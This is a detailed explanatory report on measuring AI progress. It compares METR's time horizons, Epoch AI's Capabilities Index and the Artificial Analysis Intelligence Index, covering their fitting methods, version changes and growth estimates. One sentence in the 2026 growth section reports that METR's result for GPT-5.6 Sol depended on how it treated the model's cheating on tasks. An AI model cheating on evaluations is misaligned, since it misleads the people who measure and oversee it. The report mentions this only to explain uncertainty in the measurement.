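Because each model has its own slope, two models' curves can also cross. A model with a 50% horizon of 173 minutes and a slope of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 43 minutes, so it would be behind Opus 4.5 at 50% and ahead of it at 80%. This cannot happen in the ECI, where slopes vary by benchmark, not by model. METR's data may not support separate slopes for each model. When METR compared ways of fitting the curve, a single slope shared by all models best predicted the results on left-out families. With a shared slope, the ratio of the two horizons would be the same for every model, so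 the 80% horizon would add no information to the 50% one.

### How well human time predicts success

Across the whole suite, the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of how often models succeed at it. Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all their models on each task and plotted the averages against the logarithm of human time. The straight line through the points had an R² of 0.83.

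Much of the variation that task length does not explain is not random, because the models tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.38 between pairs of models. Some tasks are therefore harder for AI systems than the time people need would suggest. Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear success criteria or a changing environment, and found that success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each additional kind, among tasks of the same length.

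A change that makes a task take longer for people can make it easier for a model. This happened with one HCAST task, in which the solver has to find a fact in a folder of reports. Kwa and colleagues gave the files meaningless names and removed the name of the report from the question. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. With the original wording, o1 often searched for the exact name in the question, didn't find it because the report used a slightly different one, and guessed.

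### The long tasks in TH1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced TH1.0 with a larger suite, TH1.1 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Of TH1.1's 228 tasks, 157 come from HCAST, 66 from SWAA and 5 from RE-Bench.

| Length of task for a person | Number of tasks | Share of suite |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 66 | 29% |
| 1 minute to just under 8 hours | 131 | 57% |
| 8 hours or more | 31 | 14% |

TH1.0 had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The later version has more, which makes the estimates for strong models more precise. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes, and the upper end of its confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

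METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, or 16%, compared with 6 of 14 in TH1.0. The rest have estimated times. The suite has five RE-Bench tasks, all with a set length of eight hours. If these are the five with measured times, METR has not timed anyone successfully completing any of the other 26 long tasks. The long tasks have the most influence on the estimated horizons of the strongest models, and METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

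METR also estimates that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. A task estimated at 12 hours could easily take 3. The geometric mean of four attempts would usually be within a factor of about 1.6. Korenblit refitted METR's data to include the error in human times and found that these errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, so a few times are probably very far off.

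Errors in the rated task lengths raise the 50% horizons of models near the top of the suite, because the longest ratings in any noisy list are more likely to be too long than too short. They also mix easier and harder tasks at every rated length, which flattens the curve and lowers the 80% horizons. To estimate the size of these effects, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. The correction barely changed the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, but lowered Opus 4.6's by roughly a third. METR warns that the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

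### Letting the models' results set the difficulty

Other researchers have refitted METR's data with difficulties estimated from the models' results, which tests how much the human times distort the scale. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) fitted a standard item response model to METR's 170 tasks and four other benchmarks without using the human times. Each task had its own difficulty and slope. The fitted difficulties of METR's tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, with an R² of 0.81, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to a task about 2.26 times as long.

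They used this line to predict how long people would need for tasks METR had never timed. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, 92% of the predictions were between half and double the time taken by the first human team to solve the challenge. The test excluded every challenge that no model had solved, so it provides little evidence about the hardest tasks.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a task's expected difficulty depend on how long it takes humans but allows each task to be harder or easier than its length suggests. It estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long, and that a task two standard deviations harder is as hard as an average task about 23 times as long.

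This is consistent with the high R² values because METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours, a factor of about 100,000. Over that range, human time can explain four fifths of the variation in difficulty and still predict a single task's difficulty poorly. Some of the factor of 4.7 must come from errors in the human times. But if those errors are independent of real differences in difficulty, removing the noise that METR found in researchers' estimates would still leave a factor of about 3.

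The post also argues that this variation makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. The argument depends on whether "80%" refers to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a randomly chosen task of that length. If a model has an 80% chance on the average task, and half the tasks of that length are two logits easier and half are two logits harder, it will succeed on 97% of the easier ones and 35% of the harder ones, or 66% overall. Its 80% horizon is therefore shorter for a random task than for an average one. At 50% the two horizons are the same, because the gains and losses cancel out. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the post estimates an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for an average task and 0.8 minutes for a random one, while METR had reported about 15 minutes.

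Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's curve is fitted to all tasks of a given length, hard and easy, and so comes closer to the horizon for a random task. The post's author agreed that the post was wrong to say that METR measures the horizon for an average task. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, reported that his own Bayesian version of the model gives 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, not ten times shorter. He suspects that *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* overestimates the variation in difficulty because it treats tasks with measured and estimated times alike, so errors in the estimates look like differences in difficulty. The claim of a tenfold error is therefore doubtful, but the disagreement shows how much the 80% horizon depends on assumptions that hardly affect the 50% one.

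Inferring difficulty from models' results does not settle which model is ahead either. Liu and colleagues ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first, while the ECI at the time ranked Gemini 3 Pro first. Since both methods infer difficulty this way, they think the different choice of benchmarks is probably the cause.

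## Indices that average a chosen set of benchmarks

A basket index needs no item response model, only a weighted sum:

index(*m*) = *w*₁ × *s*₁(*m*) + *w*₂ × *s*₂(*m*) + …

Here *s*₁(*m*) is model *m*'s score on the first benchmark, from 0 to 100, *w*₁ is that benchmark's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The formula has no terms for difficulty or slope. In the ECI, a score's influence depends on the benchmark's fitted curve, whereas the publisher of a basket index sets it in advance. The average also can't handle missing scores, so every model has to take every test.

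### What the Intelligence Index contains

The main example is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 5.0.1, which has nine tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | Attempts at each | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office work from simulated projects lasting several weeks | 91 | 1 | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business software | 657 | 1 | 5% |
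| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real open-source software | 132 | 3 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work through a command line | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work through a command line | 70 | 3 | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall facts without making them up | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
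| HLE-Diamond | Expert-level academic questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

The first three tests form a category called Knowledge Work, the next two Coding, the next two Science and the last two General. Each category counts for a quarter of the total. Raschka (2026) calculated scores of 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 for Mistral Large 4 in the four categories. Their average is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0.

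A task on one test can count for much more than a task on another. Each CritPt problem is worth a quarter of an index point, 25 times as much as an HLE-Diamond question. When version 5.0 came out in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Astra could have closed that gap by solving four more of CritPt's physics problems on every attempt.

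AA-Briefcase scores models with Elo ratings, a system known from chess, rather than percentages. Language models compare two models' work on the same task, and Artificial Analysis combines their verdicts with pass/fail checks to calculate the ratings. To fit a rating into the average, the company subtracts 500, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. The company freezes a model's rating when the model joins the index, so models added later do not change its total.

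The company runs the tests itself, using the same prompting strategy and evaluation criteria for every model. If a request to a model fails, the company's software retries it up to 30 times. Staff review any question that fails every time, and the company does not publish results affected by persistent failures. Some providers block certain questions, which can lower a model's score, but the company considers the effect immaterial.

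A model can have several scores because developers let users choose how much it reasons before answering. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. That is almost three times the gap between Opus 5.5 and Google's best model in the October ranking, Gemini 4 Argon.

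### How averaging compresses gains near 0% and 100%

Suppose an index gives equal weight to an easy test and a hard one. Model A scores 95% and 10%, and Model B scores 97% and 20%.

| | Model A | Model B | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 95% | 97% | 2 | 0.53 |
| Hard test | 10% | 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| Average of the two | 52.5% | 58.5% | 6 | 0.67 |

B's lead on the hard test is five times its lead on the easy one when measured in percentage points, but only one and a half times when measured in logits.

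The average also shrinks both gaps. If A had scored 50% on each test, the same leads in logits would put B at 63% and 69%, and the average gap would be 16 points instead of 6. The gap between two models on a basket index therefore depends partly on how well the difficulty of the tests matches the models' ability.

Averaging scores can rank models differently from averaging their logits. For example, Model C might score 99% and 10% on two benchmarks, while Model D scores 95% and 15%. D has the higher average score, 55% to 54.5%, but C has the higher mean logit, 1.2 to 0.6.

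An average of the scores is sometimes a better guide than logits, because logits magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key when scores are near 100%.

### What changes between versions

Publishers of basket indices can reduce the compression by replacing saturated tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June 2026 and GPQA Diamond, which Epoch AI also uses, in September, both because of saturation.

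The index has changed often since it began in January 2024. Version 2.1 lasted one day in August 2025, and the company has released eight versions since June 2026, counting small revisions. The table gives the weights, in percent, in three of the 2026 versions.

| Test | v4.1.1 (August) | v4.3 (September) | v5.0 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | 20 | 10 | – |
| AA-Briefcase | – | 15 | 15 |
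| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 14 | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | 5 | 5 |
| GDP.pdf | – | 10 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench | 16 (version 2.1) | 10 (version 4.0) | 10 (version 4.0) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8 | 10 | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | – | – | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | – | – | 15 |
| CritPt | 6 | 10 | 10 (v2, hard subset) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12 | 10 | 10 (HLE-Diamond) |
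| GPQA Diamond | 6 | – | – |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 6 | 5 | – |
| AA-Omniscience | 12 | 15 | 15 (v1.1) |

These changes alter the scores of models that have not changed. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 with 63 points but scored 51 on version 4.3, where GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first with 53. Scores fell partly because the new tests were hard. GDP.pdf, for example, gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion. Astra, the best model on it, met them all on 31% of attempts, which added about 3 of a possible 10 points to its total.

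A new version can change the gaps between models as well as lower their scores, so readers cannot correct for it by adjusting every score by the same amount. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* gave an early summary of the company's results, in which Astra scored about the same on the index as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 4 September, with version 4.2, Artificial Analysis reported a 4-point lead for Astra. By 9 September, on version 4.3, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the lead at 6 points.

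In the published results, most of those 6 points come from AA-Omniscience, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AA-Briefcase. Astra's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, which measures how readily a model gives a wrong answer instead of saying that it does not know, was 51%, against 92% for Sol. At a weight of 5%, this difference adds 2.1 points. Astra's lead of 19.2 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 adds 1.9, and its lead of about 90 Elo points on AA-Briefcase adds 0.7 if the current conversion applies. AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf and the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience add about 0.4 each. These contributions total 5.9, so the differences on the other tests roughly cancel out. An advantage of a basket index is that anyone who has the scores can recalculate the total with different weights.

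The company said that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches, but that frontier models were improving too fast to wait for version 5.0, which it had been preparing for months. The new tests changed the size of Astra's lead over Sol within days of the first results, and a reader who saw only the totals could have mistaken this for a change in the models.

Smaller revisions change scores less. For version 4.1.1, the company replaced the language models that grade three of the tests and updated τ³-Banking. Most totals changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

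The company has also given more weight to private tests, whose questions or answers it does not publish, so that developers cannot tune their models to them. Their share of the index rose from about a fifth in version 4.1 to 60% in version 5.0. However, outsiders cannot check the questions for mistakes or repeat the measurement.

In version 5.0, the gap between the overall leader and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12. IT之家 attributes this to the private tests and the greater weight on practical tasks, arguing that models tuned to public questions lost an artificial advantage. That may be right, but the harder tests added in the new version could have widened the gap on their own. The 12-point figure also counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its developer had not yet released its weights. The best models with released weights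 scored 32, 26 points behind Opus 5.5.

### Why the versions do not form one series

A chart of the top scores from successive versions would be very misleading. AIgazine gives the top score on version 3.0, which Artificial Analysis used until December 2025, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives the top score for November 2026. The other scores come from Artificial Analysis itself.

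| Date | Version | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 3.0 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 | 73 |
| June 2026 | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| August 2026 | 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
| September 2026 | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
| October 2026 | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| November 2026 | 5.0 or 5.0.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |

The best AI models have lower scores in the table for November 2026 than for a year earlier because the tests had become harder, so the scores do not form a single series. Version 5.0 followed version 4.1.1 by less than three months and kept none of its tests unchanged, so the two totals have no component in common.

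Scores from the old and new versions can be compared only if the same models are tested on both. The simplest solution is to rerun every old model on the new version. Another is to rerun only some of them and estimate how scores on the two versions relate, but the case of Astra and Sol shows that a single correction would not fit every model.

Artificial Analysis reruns or regrades all its published results when a revision is small. It did so for version 4.1.1 and for version 5.0.1, when it regraded every model on CritPt. After a large revision, far fewer models have new scores. Six days after version 5.0 came out, Raschka found totals for only 15 of the 87 models in his gallery that had a page on the company's site. Older models had no new score at that point, though more totals may have followed. Raschka therefore stores version 4.3.2 and version 5.0 scores separately, and lists a model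 without a new total as "N/A" even if it has an old one.

Reruns can be expensive. Among the ten highest-scoring models on version 5.0, IT之家 reports an average cost per task between $0.96 and $13.04.

In June, Artificial Analysis still described its Intelligence Index as a metric for "tracking AI progress". In October it launched a separate measure for long-term trends, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. According to IT之家, the new index places the main language models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale and draws on Epoch AI's method for the ECI. The Intelligence Index remains the company's measure of the current frontier.

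The version changes also make it hard to relate the Intelligence Index to METR's time horizons. Fitting a line between the two requires many models with both a horizon and a score on the same version. METR has measured models released over several years, while a version of the index may last only weeks and may never cover older models. The Progress Index is a better candidate for this comparison because its scores go back to 2022.

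### Other averages, and who publishes them

Artificial Analysis also publishes Capability Indexes, weighted averages that each cover a profession or field, such as law, healthcare or finance. The weights depend on how often a capability appears in that field's real tasks. The company takes its categories of work from a scheme modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. In the Finance & Accounting Index, AA-Briefcase has a weight of 30%, twice its weight in the Intelligence Index, because the company uses it to represent planning and carrying out work in several steps. A model can therefore rank differently on the two indices even though its test results are the same.

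Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index scores a model together with the software through which programmers use it, so the results partly reflect the quality of that software. In September, Astra in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code both scored 62 points. Astra led Sol by 7 points, mainly because of Terminal-Bench 4.0, although it scored lower than Sol on another component, DeepSWE.

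In its report on the third quarter of 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) advertised subscriptions for AI labs and other businesses, so its customers can include developers whose models it ranks. Subscriptions started at $3,000 a quarter, and the services included benchmarking support. Companies with their own business in AI also created some of the tests it uses. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, created FrontierCode; the software company Zapier created AutomationBench; and Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, created GDP.pdf.

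## Growth on both scales since 2023

Epoch AI and METR both estimate growth by fitting a straight line through the frontier models, those that set a new best score when they came out. Epoch AI fits the line to the ECI scores, and METR fits it to the logarithm of the time horizon.

### The published rates

Epoch AI uses ECI scores as of 1 September 2026 to draw separate trend lines for non-reasoning models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. The line for non-reasoning models covers ten models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and rises 6 points a year. The line for reasoning models covers thirteen, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and rises 14 points a year.

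The reasoning line also starts higher, at 137.3 on the day o1-mini came out, about 5 points above the non-reasoning line. The scores of individual models show the same jump. The frontier rose 3.8 points in the fifteen months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 12.7 points in the next six months, up to the release of o1.

When METR (2026) introduced TH1.1, it estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196.5 days among models released since 2019, every 130.8 days among those released since 2023, and every 88.6 days among those released since 2024. Doubling every 88.6 days multiplies the horizon by 17 in a year, while doubling every 196.5 days multiplies it by less than 4. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had a TH1.0 horizon. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, models as old as GPT-2 needed different software to attempt the tasks, and some had been too far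 behind the frontier to affect the trend. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) estimated the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, or about 128 days.

### The rates in one unit

When Epoch AI launched the index, about 5 ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, a rise of *g* points a year is equivalent to the horizon doubling every 365 × 5/*g* days. The table uses this conversion throughout. The last two ECI rows come from a different Epoch AI fit, which models the frontier as a line whose slope changes in April 2024.

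| Trend | Published rate | Doubling time in days | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, non-reasoning models | 6 points a year | 304 | 6 |
| ECI, reasoning models | 14 points a year | 130 | 14 |
| ECI, before April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 219 | 8.3 |
| ECI, after April 2024 | 15.5 points a year | 118 | 15.5 |
| 50% horizon, since 2019 | 196.5 days | 196.5 | 9.3 |
| 50% horizon, since 2023 | 130.8 days | 130.8 | 14.0 |
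| 50% horizon, since 2024 | 88.6 days | 88.6 | 20.6 |
| 80% horizon | 4.2 months | 128 | 14.3 |

If 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, the ECI's growth of 14 points a year implies a doubling time within a day of METR's estimate for the period since 2023. METR's estimate for the period since 2024 is much faster, and the ECI's growth would match it only if 3.4 points corresponded to a doubling.

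The close match is partly luck, because the two rates cover different periods. METR's line since 2023 includes the slow months before reasoning models, and the ECI's reasoning line leaves them out. A straight line through the scores in Epoch AI's table for all fourteen models that led the ECI between March 2023 and December 2025 rises about 13 points a year. Without GPT-4, the only one from 2023, it rises about 16. At 5 points per doubling, those rates mean a doubling every 142 days since 2023 and every 114 days since 2024. METR's doubling times for the same periods are 131 and 89 days.

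Over equal periods, the horizon has grown somewhat faster than the index implies, from either start date. The two would agree at about 4.6 ECI points per doubling of the horizon since 2023, or 3.9 since 2024. Any rate that starts in 2023 rests on so little data that dropping one model raises the ECI's slope by a quarter.

### Eight models on both scales

The next table lists eight models that have both scores. The ECI values and their 90% intervals are from Epoch AI's September table. The time horizons are METR's, measured on TH1.1, and the rounded value for o1 is from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

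| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 139.7–143.1 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed point | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 148.0–152.7 | 320 minutes |
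| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 151.7–155.1 | 394 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 | 719 minutes |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | 390 minutes |

The Opus 4.6 horizon reflects METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The other recent horizons are METR's original figures, so Opus 4.6's lead is probably a little larger than it looks.

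Some pairs of models rank differently on the two scales. On the ECI, o1 is slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 is level with Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.3 Codex is ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. In each pair the Claude model has the longer horizon, by a factor of 1.5 in the first two and 1.8 in the third. The ECI gaps are small enough to be noise, but the horizon gaps all favour Anthropic. Because METR's tasks are mostly software, this fits the weak evidence Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic optimises more for code.

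METR and Epoch AI also don't always run a model the same way. On TH1.0, METR ran o1, o3 and GPT-5 at their medium reasoning setting, while the scores behind the ECI came from the high setting, according to data Epoch AI published with its earlier analysis. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a smaller reasoning budget than Epoch AI did. The two numbers in the same row may therefore describe somewhat different versions of one model.

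### Why the horizon has outpaced the index

The figure of 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon dates from when TH1.0 was METR's only suite, and the change to TH1.1 explains part of the difference. GPT-4 and GPT-5 can be compared on both suites, and their ECI scores differ by 23.8 points. On TH1.0, GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes and GPT-5's was 137 minutes, a difference of 4.7 doublings, or 5.1 points per doubling. On TH1.1, GPT-4's horizon is a third shorter and GPT-5's is more than 50% longer, which makes the difference 5.9 doublings, or 4.0 points per doubling.

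Neither model changed between measurements, but the new suite puts their time horizons further apart. This alone brings the conversion close to the 3.9 points per doubling implied by growth rates since 2024. Combining the old suite's 5 points per doubling with a doubling time from the new suite will show a gap even if progress on the two scales matches exactly.

The two frontiers also consist of different models. Between June 2024 and November 2025, nine models set a record on the ECI, and only one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came from Anthropic. Eleven models set a record on TH1.0 in the same period, and five were Claude models. Several of the ECI's leaders, such as o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, have no measured time horizon, because METR skips some releases and measures others late. If Claude models do better on METR's tasks than their ECI scores would predict, the horizon frontier will rise faster than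 the index because it includes more of them.

A third possibility is that the relation between the scales has changed at the top, where the horizons are least certain. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. That interval spans a factor of 13, or 3.7 doublings, which is eleven months of progress at METR's rate since 2024. The ECI interval for the same model is 3.3 points wide, which is about three months of progress at 14 points a year. The index can therefore date a change of pace in 2026 more precisely than the horizon can, although its interval reflects only uncertainty within the fit, not the choice of benchmarks.

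The 80% horizon fits the index better. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew 1.8-fold, but the 80% horizon grew 1.3-fold, from 55 to 70 minutes. The ECI rose 1.7 points, which at 5 points per doubling also predicts a 1.3-fold gain. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* states the 5-point rule for the 80% horizon. Commenters on the forum essay *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6 lies on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on METR's 80% chart but looks like a leap on the 50% chart. They disagreed about whether this means that growth is slowing or that noise has inflated the latest 50% estimates. The 80% horizon depends heavily on the fitted slope, so its agreement with the ECI over one pair of models is suggestive at most.

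### The acceleration of 2024

Both scales show faster growth from some point in 2024. The estimates of its size are fairly close, but the dates are not.

Epoch AI tested whether growth in the ECI had changed pace, using data on 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept the 17 models that set a record, fitted a line with one bend, and tried 5,000 dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, an acceleration that Epoch AI rounds to 90%. The 90% interval for the ratio of the new slope to the old is 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. In METR's time horizon data, Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

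The two speed-ups could be the same size, since 1.4 times lies inside the ECI's range. October 2024 is just two months outside the ECI's range of dates. Neither result is certain, because a search for the best bend can find one even in data with no real change in trend.

Ho and colleagues estimated that progress became 1.95 times as fast. This is close to Epoch AI's figure for the ECI, but the two aren't independent, since they use the same method and largely the same scores. METR's estimated doubling time fell from 7 months to about 4, which is 1.75 times as fast. That comparison probably understates the change, because the 7-month figure comes from a trend line that starts in 2019 and extends into the faster period, so it overstates the pace before 2024. *METR Time Horizons* reports growth of about 3-fold a year before 2024 and about 10-fold a year since, which is about twice as fast on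 a logarithmic scale.

Reasoning models are a plausible cause of the faster growth, but the first came out in September 2024, five months after the bend in the ECI. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the faster METR trend even earlier, to February or March 2024, and objects that several models without built-in reasoning lie on the faster line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet supports the objection, since it was not a reasoning model but reached a horizon of 19 minutes on TH1.0 in June 2024, more than double the previous record of 8.6 minutes.

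The shape of Epoch AI's fit may partly explain the early date on the ECI. The fit is a continuous line with a bend, so it can follow a jump of 12.7 points in six months only by steepening before the jump. In April 2024, the best ECI score was 127.6, just 1.4 points above GPT-4's from a year earlier. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet added another 2.4 points by June, so growth had probably picked up a little before the first reasoning model.

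Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models, without requiring them to join up. It does this for both the ECI and the logarithm of the TH1.1 horizon, and on each measure these separate fits predicted later scores best. Both show a one-off jump with reasoning models, followed by a trend two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves predicted later scores nearly as well, so the data do not determine the exact rate. Epoch AI also warns that reasoning models arrived alongside heavier reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) and more computing power spent on each answer, so the split cannot show which of these caused the change.

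### Growth in 2026

The ECI frontier has not changed pace again. It rose 12.5 points from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 15 points a year. Fable 5 scored 162.5, close to the 162.0 that the reasoning line gives for its release date. No model in Epoch AI's data had beaten that score by 1 September, when the line had reached 165. Epoch AI expects the next frontier model after that date to score between 162 and 171, so a pause of one summer is still within the normal scatter.

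*METR Time Horizons*, written early in the year, predicted that growth would slow back towards a doubling every 7 months in 2026 or 2027, because developers could not keep increasing reinforcement learning so quickly. The ECI had shown no such slowdown by June. The time horizon data cannot confirm or rule one out, because METR has few firm values for models newer than Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating.

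The two scales gave different impressions of Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, which many readers took as a break in the trend. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model is not far off trend on the ECI, citing a chart by Naam. The model has no general ECI, so the chart must rest on some other estimate.

Scores on Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, have grown faster since October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since then as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff saw the company's unpublished data during the investigation. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate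 of 1.7, and the higher figure includes models that Anthropic had not released.

Scores on the public ECI are consistent with a smaller speed-up. Anthropic's best public score rose about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose about 22 points a year through Claude Fable 5 in June, or 18 through Claude Opus 5 in July, which is 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast. During the same period, the frontier across all developers improved at its earlier rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been 3 points behind GPT-5, and Claude Fable 5 took the lead, so Anthropic's public models improved faster partly by catching up, as Naam argues. Catching up cannot explain away the AECI result, which includes unreleased models, but it does mean that one company can accelerate without the frontier accelerating.

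METR is cautious about the figure of 1.9. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, METR noted that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to check. METR also noted that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Outsiders have little evidence for checking the wider conclusions, since Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative.

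On 20 November 2026, METR staff published new capability measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

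## Simulations and tests of whether progress has sped up

Fitting a line with one bend to real scores produces a ratio of the slopes before and after the bend, even if the pace of progress never changed. Ho and colleagues tested how reliable such ratios are by running their method on artificial data, where they knew whether and when progress had sped up. Anthropic now uses a similar ratio to judge whether AI is speeding up its own research.

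### Artificial models and benchmarks

Ho and colleagues began with a line for the capability of models over time, which becomes *N* times as steep at a chosen date *t*₀:

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ + *gt* up to *t*₀

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ + *gt*₀ + *Ng*(*t* − *t*₀) after *t*₀

They based the ordinary pace, *g*, on the 0.55 units a year (about 13 ECI points) they had measured for real frontier models. A second line, which sets the difficulty of new benchmarks, rises at the ordinary pace throughout.

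In the paper's example settings, 600 models come out at random dates over ten years, and each model's capability differs from the capability line by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each model takes a random quarter of the 30 benchmarks, and the researchers drop any scores below 5% or above 95%. This gives 60 models a year with up to seven or eight scores each, close to the average of seven in the real data.

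Ho and colleagues then test whether the method can recover the speed-up from the scores alone. They fit a line with one bend to the estimated capabilities, focusing on frontier models, and estimate the date of the bend as part of the fit. They count a speed-up as detected if the later slope is more than twice the earlier one.

### How soon the method finds a speed-up

The method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when noise was ordinary and all models sped up. The researchers then varied the noise, the size of the speed-up (two, four or eight times the old pace), and whether all models or only a quarter sped up.

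| Change in the simulation | Effect on the time to detection |
|---|---|
| Noise rises from half the baseline to four times the baseline | 4.1 times as long |
| All models speed up, instead of a quarter | 27% shorter |
| Pace rises fourfold, instead of twofold or eightfold | Slightly shorter |

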